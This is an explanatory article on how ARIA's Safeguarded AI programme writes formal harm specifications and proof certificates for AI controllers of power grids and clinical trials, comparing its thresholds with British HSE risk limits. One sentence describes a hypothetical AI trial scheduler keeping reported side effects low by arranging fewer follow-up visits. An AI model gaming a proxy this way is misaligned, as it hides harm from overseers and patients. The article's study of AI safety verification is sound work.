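# How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme specifies harm in power grids, supply chains and clinical trials

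## The programme and the parts of a harm specification

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk, high-reward science. It began with the idea that an AI system should run something like a power grid only after its makers have proved that the probability of harm stays below an agreed limit. Parliament created the agency through the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), and it formally started in January 2023, according to the UK Government's *Research agency supporting high risk, high reward research formally established* (2023). The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. Work started in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

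David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer and the programme's first director, made the case for the programme in its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He cites the warning of AI researchers and company heads that AI could cause human extinction, and argues that the usual checks before release cannot rule out failure. Evaluations test a model on a finite set of questions, and red teams of skilled users try to provoke failures. Both can find faults, but they give little assurance about inputs that nobody tried.

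Dalrymple would rather have a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition. He draws it as a test that a system must pass before deployment, roughly as follows:

$$\forall C \in I:\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{trajectory is unsafe}\;\big|\;\text{AI system},\,C\,\big]\;\le\;p\%$$

Here $I$ is an infinite family of possible starting conditions for the system, and $C$ is any one of them. A trajectory is one complete course of events from $C$. The answer to "is it unsafe?" is recorded as 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. ARIA compared the guarantees it hoped for to those that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

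### Why grids, supply chains and trials

Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain. An AI system, either advising people or acting by itself, would have to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His candidate domains were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating channels in 5G mobile networks.

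ARIA calls such settings "cyber-physical". Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, published a thesis in May 2026 under the old title, *Safeguarded AI*. *Safeguarded AI* defines cyber-physical systems as those in which software, data and decisions interact with physical or operational processes. A power grid fits this definition however it is read. A clinical trial fits mainly because the definition includes "operational" processes, and Ammann's list of possible applications groups trials with epidemiology and weather prediction under scientific modelling.

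Dalrymple also gave criteria for a good first domain. Its problems should range from one that is almost trivial to one so large that solving it would change the field. Experts should already understand the phenomenon and be able to measure it, so that the difficulty comes from the number of components. Small errors in the initial state should not swamp the prediction. Lack of trust should be the current obstacle to automation, and the data should be free of systemic bias, or the team should have a plan for dealing with it. The domain should also offer benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year and have an existing method to compare against.

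Power grids meet nearly all of these criteria because engineers know the equations, networks come in every size, and control rooms already balance supply with demand. Clinical trials are a harder case because their purpose is to find out how a new drug affects patients. Experts know only the statistics and logistics in advance. The criteria also affect which harms teams are likely to specify. A domain qualifies based on what people can measure and predict there, so harms that are hard to measure may be left out before a team starts writing its specification.

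### From world model to certificate

Suppose an AI controller decides when the batteries on a regional grid charge and discharge. Dalrymple's workflow, which he called a "gatekeeper", starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that can be used to compute the consequences of the controller's actions. The model has a state space (here the line flows, the charge in each battery and the weather) and rules for how the state changes, called its dynamics.

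Fine-tuned AI models help people build this world model. They read scientific papers, pull parameters out of spreadsheets and engineering drawings, question experts and propose changes. Humans review each change much as programmers review a patch to shared code. Dalrymple limited these assistants to roughly human level, while the AI that searches for proofs and acts in the world could be far stronger. The human audit matters because every later step in the workflow treats the world model as ground truth.

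The model can use probabilities for some kinds of uncertainty, such as tomorrow's wind. For others, such as how a large customer will behave in an emergency, nobody has a defensible probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, proposes that the model should then list the possible behaviours and that the proof should hold for every one of them. It also ranks world models from Level 0, where there is no model, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme thesis as revised in mid-2024, aims for Levels 2 to 4. At Level 2, a machine proposes causal models and people test them against published ones. At Level 4, the model has been formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law.

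The next part is the specification, which is defined over the model's trajectories. A harm specification describes an unacceptable outcome and gives the maximum tolerated probability of that outcome. In Dalrymple's diagram, people supply the specification through "collective deliberation", in a dialogue with an AI model about risks and benefits.

Training the controller comes next. It resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, but the resulting controller must also be easy to verify. If the verifier finds a case where the controller breaks the specification, that case can be added to the training data. Dalrymple also wanted a backup controller that performs less well but is safe in more situations. In one design he cites, the main controller proposes an action, such as discharging a battery, and a verifier checks whether the backup could very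 probably still return the grid to a stable state afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, since the check at the previous step already established that it could very probably recover from the current state.

Finally the AI has to hand over a certificate, that is, evidence that the controller meets its specification in the world model. Dalrymple expected most of the properties in question to have this form:

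$$\forall \theta\in\Theta:\quad P\big(B(x(t_1(\theta)),\theta)\;\big|\;A(x(t_0(\theta)),\theta)\big)\in[\,l(\theta),u(\theta)\,]$$

In words, for every setting $\theta$ of the unknowns, if condition $A$ holds of the state $x$ at time $t_0$, the probability that $B$ holds at time $t_1$ is between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. For the batteries, $A$ might be "every line is within its rating at noon", $B$ might be "some line is overloaded at one o'clock", and $u$ might be one in ten thousand.

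Finding such a proof may take a very capable AI, but checking it should not. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker would take a few hundred lines of human-written code. An operator can therefore rely on the proof without trusting the AI that produced it.

That argument fully applies only to real proofs. In mid-2024 Dalrymple widened the programme to include estimates that are certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation, as long as the method also searches for bad cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places such methods at Level 7 on its scale for verifiers and reserves strong guarantees for Level 8 and above. These methods estimate the probability of harm but do not guarantee an upper bound on it.

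### The technical areas and their numbers

ARIA divided the work into technical areas (TAs) and has since reassigned their labels. In the first thesis, TA1 covered the mathematical language, the software that stores models and checks proofs, and the interfaces for using them. TA2 was machine learning, and TA3 applied the result to real domains. Because the tools did not exist yet, Dalrymple planned for the first applications teams to draft their models and specifications by hand.

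Work on who should set specifications and acceptable levels of risk began in the machine-learning area, as a "sociotechnical gate". The revised thesis moved it into TA1 as TA1.4. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained why the agency had stopped selecting a recipient for the £18 million machine-learning award, as the programme began a change of direction that led to cybersecurity. Ammann's thesis then renumbered the programme's areas to close the gap.

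| Work | Label in 2024 | Label since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, software and interfaces | TA1, Scaffolding | TA1, Tooling |
| Who sets specifications and acceptable risk | TA2.4, then TA1.4 | TA1.4 |
| Machine learning | TA2 | cancelled |
| Real domains | TA3 | TA2, Applications |

"TA2" therefore means machine learning in documents written before May 2026 and applications in later ones. The pilots on grids, medicines and trials started under the label TA3.

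### Why the specification has to reach the world

Engineers can already prove some properties of neural networks without a world model. The usual example is adversarial robustness, which requires that a small change to the input not change the output. For an image classifier $f$ and a picture $x$, this means that $f(x')=f(x)$ for every $x'$ within some small distance of $x$. The proof requires only the network, the picture and the distance.

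Dalrymple grants that specifications of this type are enough for robustness, but not for "any physical kind of safety". For example, the battery controller could be perfectly robust, sending the same command for all nearby meter readings, and still overload a line. The same command would do no damage on another day, because whether it harms anyone depends on the state of the grid and on who is connected to it. A description of the controller's inputs and outputs doesn't include this information.

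Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing input-output relations from input-*outcome* relations. Their example is a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Specifying which advice is harmful would require a very detailed model of the world, because the answer depends on many kinds of facts about it. Looking at outcomes can also make specification easier. For example, engineers can define safety for a self-driving car as a whole, even though nobody has a formal definition of correct object recognition for it.

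The world may be too complicated to model this well. The paper gives several answers to this objection. A model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. An AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The second answer concerns systems much more capable than a battery controller, so it is of little use to a grid operator. The third is sound, but limited. Engineers can dispute an assumption once it is written down, but it may still be false, in which case the certificate's proof is correct for the model but does not apply to the real grid. For this reason the paper also calls for monitoring during operation, to detect when incoming data no longer match the model.

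### Five choices

The writer of a harm specification about events must decide who or what counts, which outcome is a harm, what to compare that outcome with, which conditions and period the specification covers, and what threshold applies. Two teams with the same controller and world model can reach opposite verdicts because they made these decisions differently.

Dalrymple's first formula sets a bound on the probability that someone is harmed. It covers a set of possible victims, and whoever applies the formula has to say who belongs to that set. For a power grid, the set might include household customers, maintenance crews, or a patient on a ventilator at home. If a team lists only the network company's equipment, a controller that cuts off a hospital to save a transformer will still meet the specification. Dalrymple identified the general risk that the people a system affects may have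 had too little say in its specification.

The harm predicate is the part of the specification that determines whether a given course of events has harmed a person or thing. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about edge cases. In a narrow domain, the specification can often use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for harm, such as grid frequency. A proxy that tracks harm well in normal use can stop tracking it once an AI optimises against it, so a more capable AI requires a more accurate predicate. For example, an AI that schedules a clinical trial and has to keep reported side effects low could do so by arranging fewer follow-up visits.

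A harm specification also needs a baseline, because some patients in a trial will die and some medicines will run short whatever the AI does. Dalrymple proposed counting an outcome as harm only if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing, and Ammann still gives this comparison as her example of a specification. An author could instead compare the AI with the human operators it replaces, which can change whether the same event counts as harm.

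Conditions and period fix how far the guarantee reaches. A bound that a team has proved for ordinary winters tells an operator nothing about an exceptional storm. The revised thesis also steers specifications towards harm "that might be caused from within the system itself", which narrows the field again. As for the period, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a small calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a controller proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

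$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, that comes to 99% after ten steps but only 37% after a thousand. They therefore suggest that operators deploy a system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues.

The threshold also depends on the period it covers. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of harm per day adds up to about 3.6% over a year if the days are independent, while the same chance per year means one harmful year in ten thousand on average. People have to choose the threshold, because it cannot be derived mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues say that it should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally through collective deliberation. They mention that regulators could use a curve that sets a tolerated yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A single percentage applies equally to a blackout in one street and a blackout across the country, unless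 each has its own specification.

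## Early 2024: a bound on the probability that someone is harmed

The first version of the thesis, which Dalrymple published in February 2024, contains one complete example of a harm specification. It limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have escaped harm if it had done nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big(\exists v{:}V\;\;\text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\text{AIController})(\omega)\big)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\text{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big)<10^{-4}$$

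Each $\omega$ in the formula fixes everything the controller does not decide, such as tomorrow's wind, which transformer is about to fail and who is at home. $\Omega$ is the space of all such conditions with their probabilities, and $\omega\sim\Omega$ means that $\omega$ is drawn at random from it. The world model has an open slot, $S$, for the controller. $S\mapsto\text{AIController}$ puts the AI into the slot, and $S\mapsto\text{DoNothing}$ puts in a controller that never acts. With the slot filled and $\omega$ fixed, the world model returns one trajectory.

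The harm predicate $\text{Harmed}(v)$ takes a trajectory and returns true or false for the person $v$, who belongs to the set $V$ of possible victims. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is at least one", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". The bracket is true when at least one person is harmed with the AI in charge but would not be harmed, under the same conditions, if the AI did nothing. As in Dalrymple's general test for deployment, true counts as 1 and false as 0, so the expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability that the bracket is true. It must stay below $10^{-4}$, or one in ten thousand.

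The example is weaker than the deployment test because it averages over all starting conditions, whereas the test requires a bound for each one. Suppose a certain kind of storm has a probability of one in 20,000 and the AI is sure to hurt someone in it. The storm adds only 0.00005 to the average, so the controller can still pass. It would fail the deployment test if the storm were one of the listed starting conditions. Averaging also requires known probabilities for $\Omega$, so the example leaves out Knightian uncertainty.

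### Four scenarios

Take an invented case with two people, A and B, and four kinds of conditions.

| Probability | With the AI in control | With the AI doing nothing | Does the formula count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9998 | nobody comes to harm | nobody comes to harm | no |
| 0.00006 | A comes to harm | nobody comes to harm | yes |
| 0.00008 | nobody comes to harm | B comes to harm | no |
| 0.00006 | A comes to harm | A comes to harm | no |

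The harm that counts under the formula has a probability of 0.00006, which is below 0.0001, so the controller passes. But A is harmed under the AI in two of the four rows, with a total probability of 0.00012, so the controller would fail a plain limit of 0.0001 on harm under the AI. Doing nothing would fail it too, because the probability that someone is harmed is then 0.00014.

No controller could meet a plain limit of this kind on deaths across a whole city. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a policy statement by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of risks from work, gives the background risk of death as typically one in a hundred a year, averaged over a lifetime. At that rate, roughly 10,000 people in a city of a million die every year, regardless of how the grid is controlled.

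Whether the controller passes also depends on how much the conditions that harm A under the AI overlap with those that would harm A without it. In the table, A comes to harm with probability 0.00012 under the AI and 0.00006 without it, and the conditions that would have hurt A anyway are among those that hurt A under the AI. If the AI instead protected A in exactly those conditions and harmed A in others, A's two rates could stay the same, but the formula would count the full 0.00012 and the controller would fail. Incident statistics cannot distinguish the two cases, because each day is observed either with the AI or without it, never both. The probability in the formula can be calculated only with a world model, in which both runs can share one $\omega$.

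### Severity, numbers, rescues and time

Because $\text{Harmed}$ is either true or false, the formula ignores how bad the harm is. If the predicate covers both injury and death, a broken wrist counts as much as a death. Someone might also be injured if the AI did nothing but die if it took control. $\text{Harmed}$ is then true in both runs, so the formula does not count the death. A second specification that covers only deaths and has its own threshold could fix this.

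Regulators have had to deal with severity too. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) explains that a risk can never be expressed as a single quantity, since it needs at least a probability and a specified event, and perhaps the event's severity. The report tries weighting deaths by years of life lost. A fatal accident typically shortens life by about 35 years and a fatal cancer from radiation, which comes later, by about 15. The cancer would therefore count as 15/35, or 0.43, of an accidental death, but the 2024 formula has no term for such a weight.

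The probability that someone is harmed also doesn't depend on the number of victims. "There is at least one" is true whether one technician gets a shock or thousands of people in a city are hurt. If each event has a probability of one in 20,000, each adds 0.00005. HSE treats the number of people at risk separately from the risk to any one of them, and calls the combined figure societal risk.

Of the three rows in the table that involve harm, B's is the most probable, and in that row the AI prevents the harm. This doesn't count in the AI's favour under the formula. If the AI saved B in one case out of a hundred and harmed A in one out of 9,000, it would prevent about ninety times as much harm as it caused and still fail. A rescue can't offset a harm within a single trajectory either. If loss of power counts as harm, a controller that cuts off one street to keep the power on in a more populated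 one has harmed someone. HSE observes that when society regulates a risk, some people end up bearing more of it and others less, and it leaves that redistribution to public discussion and representative institutions. Using the formula settles the matter beforehand in favour of whoever would have been safe without the AI.

A controller that never acts scores exactly zero because its two runs are identical. An AI can therefore meet the harm specification without being useful, so Dalrymple's workflow also requires it to meet a specification of success at the task.

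Finally, the formula specifies no time period. The threshold applies to one trajectory, and the thesis does not fix how long a trajectory lasts, so the same threshold can allow very different yearly risks. HSE's definition of risk requires either a period or a specified situation. A trajectory could serve as the situation, but only if its start and end are defined.

### One in ten thousand

Dalrymple gives no source for the number $10^{-4}$, which appears in an example. His deployment test has only the placeholder $p\%$. In an appendix, he assumes a 0.6% probability of an accident with safely designed AI, but that figure is part of a simple model of rivals racing to build advanced AI, so it does not apply to a single controller.

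British safety regulation also uses the figure of one in 10,000, although the thesis claims no connection. HSE sorts risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable for members of the public when others impose it on them for society's benefit. For workers, the limit is one in 1,000. A yearly risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Risks between these limits are in the tolerable region, where people accept a risk for its benefits provided it is as low as reasonably practicable.

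HSE had derived the upper limits earlier, for nuclear power, from the risks people already tolerated. It found that a one in 1,000 yearly risk of death was about the most that substantial groups of workers ordinarily accepted in any British industry. The riskier groups included offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofworkers, and only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, exceeded that level. HSE reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, which gave one in 10,000. This happened to equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. After the public inquiry into a new reactor at Hinkley Point, HSE kept this limit for industrial plants in general but adopted one in 100,000 as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could achieve it.

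The similarity to the thesis's threshold does not go far beyond the number itself.

| | HSE's limit for the public | Dalrymple's example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | death | "harm", not defined |
| Whose risk | one individual's | anyone's in the set $V$ |
| Period | one year | one trajectory of unstated length |
| Status | a guideline | a condition for passing |
| Below the limit | reduce further where reasonably practicable | nothing further |

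The last row of the table matters in practice. The operator of a chemical plant who has cut the risk to its neighbours to one in 20,000 a year must still consider what else could reasonably be done. A controller that scores 0.00009 on the formula passes, and the specification does not rank it below one that scores 0.00001.

HSE also warns that its upper limits "rarely bite". Most industries keep risks far below these limits, and a hazard that came close to them would usually cause public concern before anyone checked it against the limit. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about one in 21,000 a year, against a limit for workers of one in 1,000. The public's yearly risk of death from gas was about one in 1.5 million in the late 1990s. A designer who set a target of one in 10,000 for each member of the public would therefore be accepting a level of risk that British industry seldom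 imposes on anyone.

The official figures may change, at least for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define a national standard for tolerable risk. According to the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, ministers are implementing the review's recommendations and expect to finish by the end of 2027.

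### Anyone at all, or each person

The words "at least one" make the thesis's bound far stricter than a limit for each person. Write $q$ for the probability that the AI harms a given individual who would otherwise have been safe. If $N$ people face the same risk independently, the probability that at least one of them comes to harm is

$$1-(1-q)^N\approx Nq\qquad\text{when } Nq \text{ is small.}$$

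For a million people, keeping this probability below $10^{-4}$ means keeping $q$ below about $10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion. If the trajectory lasts a year and harm means death, that is a million times stricter than HSE's limit for the public and ten thousand times below the level it regards as broadly acceptable. If each person instead faced an independent risk of one in 10,000, the most that HSE would tolerate, about a hundred of the million would be harmed, and the probability that nobody was harmed would be practically zero.

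Independence matters a great deal here. In a blackout, people come to harm together. Suppose that the only danger is one event that injures all million people at once. Each person's risk then equals the probability of the event, and the formula allows it to come right up to one in 10,000. In general, if $q_v$ is the risk that the AI adds for person $v$,

$$\max_{v} q_v\;\le\;P(\text{someone comes to harm})\;\le\;\sum_{v} q_v .$$

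The left-hand side ensures that nobody's added risk can exceed the bound on the whole population. How far below that bound a person's added risk falls depends on how much the harms to different people coincide.

The formula permits at most about 0.0001 expected victims per trajectory when harms are scattered and independent, but nearly 100, about a million times as many, when a single event harms everyone. People who worry about disasters would probably want a stricter limit on the single event than on scattered harms.

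HSE has a separate criterion for multiple deaths, based on the risk that ministers had accepted for the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Over a trajectory of one year, the thesis's example would set the limit for harm to a single person at half that, or one in 10,000. The limit would be the same for harm to 50 people or 50,000.

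A specification can distinguish between accidents of different sizes if its author replaces "at least one" with a count:

$$P\big(\text{the AI harms } n \text{ or more people who would otherwise be safe}\big)<f(n)\quad\text{for every } n.$$

The function $f$ acts as a limit line on an FN-curve, the safety engineer's plot of how often accidents might kill $N$ or more people against $N$. The formula in the thesis sets a limit only for $n=1$. This limit also covers larger accidents, because an event that harms fifty people also harms one, but no stricter limit applies to them. Setting $f(1)=10^{-4}$ and $f(1000)=10^{-7}$ would keep the original bound and add a stricter one for accidents that harm 1,000 or more people.

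The choice of $V$ also changes how strict the bound is, even though the formula stays the same. HSE usually calculates risk for a hypothetical person in some fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. If $V$ contains only one such person, "at least one" can only mean that person, so the formula becomes an ordinary limit on individual risk. Including every resident in $V$ gives the far stricter bound above.

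### The general template

Dalrymple expected most certificates to concern the conditional statements in his workflow: if $A$ holds of the system now, the probability that $B$ holds at a later time lies between $l$ and $u$. This template has no terms for harm, victims or doing nothing. It can also express a promise of good performance, for instance that after a power station trips, the grid's frequency returns to its normal band within a minute with a probability of at least 0.999. That promise uses the lower limit $l$, whereas a harm specification needs only the upper limit $u$.

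The harm formula compares two runs, while the template follows a single state over time, so the modeller can fit the formula to the template by treating the two runs as one larger system. Half of this system's state describes the world with the AI in control, and the other half describes the world in which the AI does nothing, with the same weather and breakdowns in both. Each half must also record who has been harmed so far, because $B$ refers to one moment and an injury may have happened earlier. $B$ can then be "someone has come to harm in the first half and not in the second", with $l=0$ and $u=10^{-4}$. The proof has to cover a state roughly twice as large as the original.

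What the template adds is the condition $A$. A certificate says nothing about cases in which $A$ is false, so the overall risk obeys only

$$P(B)\le u\,P(A)+P(\neg A).$$

Let $A$ be "every line is within its rating at the start", and suppose that this fails once in a thousand times. With $u=10^{-4}$, the guaranteed bound across all cases is about 0.0011, eleven times the certificate's threshold. The true risk may be much lower, but the team cannot establish that from the certificate. To recover the original bound, they would need a second certificate for overloaded starts, or evidence that such starts are much rarer than one in ten thousand.

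### "Harmed" left undefined

The thesis never defines $\text{Harmed}$. Dalrymple says only that an author can write it in the same modelling language as the dynamics, whereas the comparison between two runs and the bound on probability need an extended language for specifications. The omission fits his plan for the tools, which were to give domain experts who are not mathematicians a language for describing their own systems and how an AI might cause harm in them. He did not want ARIA's researchers to draw up an ontology (a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world and their possible relationships), because he agreed with the computer scientist Richard Sutton that the world's complexity is endless and people should not try to build it in by hand.

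Each domain therefore has to define the predicate, and the definition can decide whether a system passes. For example, a grid controller might cause a death once in a million trajectories and leave some household without power for more than four hours once in 2,000. The controller passes easily if $\text{Harmed}(v)$ means that $v$ dies, but if it means that $v$ loses power for more than four hours, the probability is 0.0005 and the controller fails by a factor of five.

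The predicate also determines what the world model must contain, because $\text{Harmed}$ can refer only to things that appear in a trajectory. A model of line flows and battery charge doesn't include patients, so a team that wants to protect someone on a ventilator at home must either add the household, the ventilator and its backup battery, or use a proxy.

Existing regulation gives limited help in choosing this bound. HSE proposes numerical criteria for only a few categories of risk, mainly those that involve death. For chemicals at work, it found that missing data often made it difficult to relate years of exposure to a probability of asthma, dermatitis or cancer, so it relied on limits for the concentration in the air that workers breathe. Most of these limits have no stated probability of harm. A team that wanted to bound the probability of injuries, or of missed doses of a medicine,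 would have to find its own number.

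## Mid-2024: harm compared with doing nothing and with the worst case

When Dalrymple revised his thesis in mid-2024, he kept the example specification's central idea that the AI should have only a small probability of harming someone who would have been safe had it done nothing. He replaced the sample predicate "Harmed" with "Injured", and added "adversarial minimisation" and "regret calculations" to the operations that a specification language should offer. He also referred readers to research by Joseph Halpern, a Cornell computer scientist who had worked with Dalrymple and colleagues on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. That research deals with how to quantify harm and how to choose actions without reliable probabilities.

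In ordinary use, "Injured" covers less than "Harmed". A family whose heating fails for an evening has been harmed but probably not injured. Injuries are easier to recognise in a trajectory, because a doctor could say whether one has occurred. But a grid team that adopted "Injured" would have to model how outages injure people, for instance by stopping a ventilator or causing a fall in the dark. The revised thesis does not define "Injured" or explain the change, and the first version did not define "Harmed" either.

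Dalrymple doesn't define adversarial minimisation either, but among his machine-learning objectives he describes an adversarial search for the worst way to settle unknowns that have no probabilities. An imaginary opponent picks those unknowns to make the controller as unsafe as possible, and the specification must hold even then. Combined with the do-nothing comparison, this gives a bound of roughly the following shape, which is an illustration and not the thesis's own formula:

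$$\max_{k\in K}\;P\big(\text{the AI injures someone who would otherwise be safe}\;\big|\;k\big)<10^{-4}$$

Each $k$ is one possible combination of values for the unknowns that have no assigned probabilities, and $K$ is the set of all these combinations. The probability $P$ covers the other unknowns, such as tomorrow's wind.

### A grid of 1,000 homes

Suppose an AI dispatches power to 1,000 homes, deciding from minute to minute which generators and batteries to use and which homes to disconnect if supply runs short. Here, "harmed" means losing power for an evening. One evening a generator fails and the AI disconnects 400 homes. Under the do-nothing comparison, whether the AI has harmed anyone depends on what would have happened to those homes without it.

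| If the AI does nothing | Homes that then lose power | Homes that count as harmed by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| nobody dispatches, and the network shuts down | 1,000 | 0 |
| the controls stay at their last setting | 600 | between 0 and 400 |
| today's operator dispatches | 100 | between 300 and 400 |

In the first row, every home would have lost power anyway, so the controller passes even if it disconnects 400 homes on every such evening. Compared with today's operator, the same controller harms at least 300 homes, and it fails unless such evenings are rarer than one in ten thousand.

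The table gives ranges because the formula compares the two runs home by home. If the AI disconnected only 100 homes, but none that the operator would have disconnected, all 100 would count as harmed, and the homes it spared would not reduce that total. A strict comparison with today's operator therefore protects the current distribution of outages, whether or not it is fair.

In the formula, "do nothing" takes the controller's place, but its effect depends on how the world model describes everything around the controller. If the AI replaces the control room, an idle AI means no dispatch, whereas if it only advises the control room, the operators keep working as before. Two teams could write the same line of code and mean different baselines, so an auditor has to read the world model to find out which one applies.

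Harm from the AI's earlier actions can also go uncounted. The revised thesis calls for "finite-horizon" guarantees, which cover a limited period, so a long deployment would need a series of them. Suppose the AI drains every battery by midnight, when a new period begins. The do-nothing run for the new period starts with the same empty batteries. If a blackout follows at breakfast in both runs, the formula counts no harm, although the AI caused the blackout by draining the batteries the day before. A team could instead start the do-nothing run from the state the grid would have reached without the AI. After a year, though, that run would describe a grid quite unlike the real one.

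Doing nothing is easier to define for a system that only answers questions, because it can decline to answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses this baseline. The designer names a harmful event $H$, and a guardrail withholds any prediction that would raise the estimated log-odds of $H$ too far above their level under abstention. Apart from a clipping of extreme values, the risk that remains is

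$$\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{guarded predictor})-\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\text{always abstain}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Unlike Dalrymple's comparison, this subtracts one overall figure from another, so harm that the system prevents in some cases can offset harm that it causes in others. The same increase on the scale can also represent very different changes in risk. An increase of 1 takes a risk of one in 10,000 to about 2.7 in 10,000, but a risk of 50% to 73%.

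### When something else would have done the damage

Comparing two runs can miss a harm even with an agreed baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes counterfactual from causal accounts of harm. The do-nothing comparison is counterfactual, meaning that a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. On a causal account, a decision harms her if it is a cause of the harm.

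The accounts disagree about pre-emption, where one cause acts before another can. Suppose the AI disconnects a street at 6.00, and an automatic relay would otherwise have disconnected it at 6.01. The street loses power for the evening either way, so the counterfactual account finds no harm, even though the AI disconnected the street and the relay never acted.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, treat the AI's command as the cause. Their test changes the action and checks whether the outcome changes, but it can hold some other facts as they actually were. The relay stayed closed that evening, and if it is held closed while the AI's command is withdrawn, the street keeps its power. The ordinary "but for" test, which checks whether the outcome would have happened without the action, is the special case in which nothing else is held fixed.

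Causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm in their definition but not sufficient. Each person also has a default utility $d$, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Let $u(o)$ be the utility of the actual outcome and $u(o')$ the utility of the outcome that the test finds for an alternative action. The harm relative to that alternative is

$$\max\big(0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\big),$$

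and the harm the action causes is the largest such value over all alternatives that pass the causal test.

The default separates harming someone from failing to help them further. Beckers and colleagues illustrate it with a $100 restaurant bill and a customary tip of 20%. If Alice has $30 in cash and leaves $20, she hasn't harmed the waiter, even though she could have given him more. If she has only $5 and leaves all of it, she hasn't harmed him either, because she couldn't have given him more. If she has $5 and leaves $1, the harm is the $4 difference between the most she could have left and what she left, or 0.04 on a scale where $100 is worth 1.

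If the default on the grid is normal supply, an idle controller can do harm. When discharging the batteries would have kept the homes supplied, leaving the batteries full is a cause of the blackout. In the 2024 formula, by contrast, inaction always scores zero. Under the normal-supply default, the AI that disconnected 400 homes also can't be excused on the grounds that a total shutdown would have been worse, since other ways of dispatching were available.

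A stricter version of the definition adds that the person must not be better off than if the AI had taken the alternative. Under this version, a one-hour disconnection that spares a street a five-hour blackout isn't a harm relative to leaving the street connected. Beckers and colleagues set the extra condition aside because they think it rarely matters. It may matter a lot for grids, because a short deliberate outage is a standard way to prevent a longer one.

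### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, stay closer to the do-nothing comparison. They pick a default action and count a harm when the person would have done better under that action. Beckers and colleagues retell the example that motivates this approach. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

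| | Recovery rate | Harm, Richens and colleagues | Harm, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

With no treatment as the default, Treatment 2 harms only the patients it kills who would otherwise have recovered. These are half of the 20% it kills, if the treatment's effect is independent of how the disease would have run. Beckers and colleagues count all 20% as harmed, because the treatment kills those patients before the disease can. They also compare every option with every other. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die under it but would have lived under Treatment 2 (a 20% chance of dying, times an 80% chance that Treatment 2 would have worked). The 46% for no treatment is not in their paper but follows from the same method, since half of untreated patients die and at least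 one of the treatments would have cured 92% of those.

They object to the do-nothing default because, under it, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A hospital that only minimised harm would therefore send patients home rather than use Treatment 2, even though Treatment 2 would save 30 more in every hundred. They say this is at odds with medical practice.

Richens and colleagues have a partial answer, because they don't minimise harm alone. They choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

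$$U[a]-\lambda\,h[a],$$

where $U$ is expected utility, $h$ is harm and $\lambda$ expresses how averse the user is to causing harm. With recovery worth 1 and death worth 0, Treatment 1 scores 0.8, Treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5. Any positive $\lambda$ favours Treatment 1. If only Treatment 2 is available, it still beats no treatment until $\lambda$ exceeds 3. They also applied their approach to a statistical model for choosing drug doses. It selected doses that were far less harmful than those chosen by average treatment effect, without giving up efficacy.

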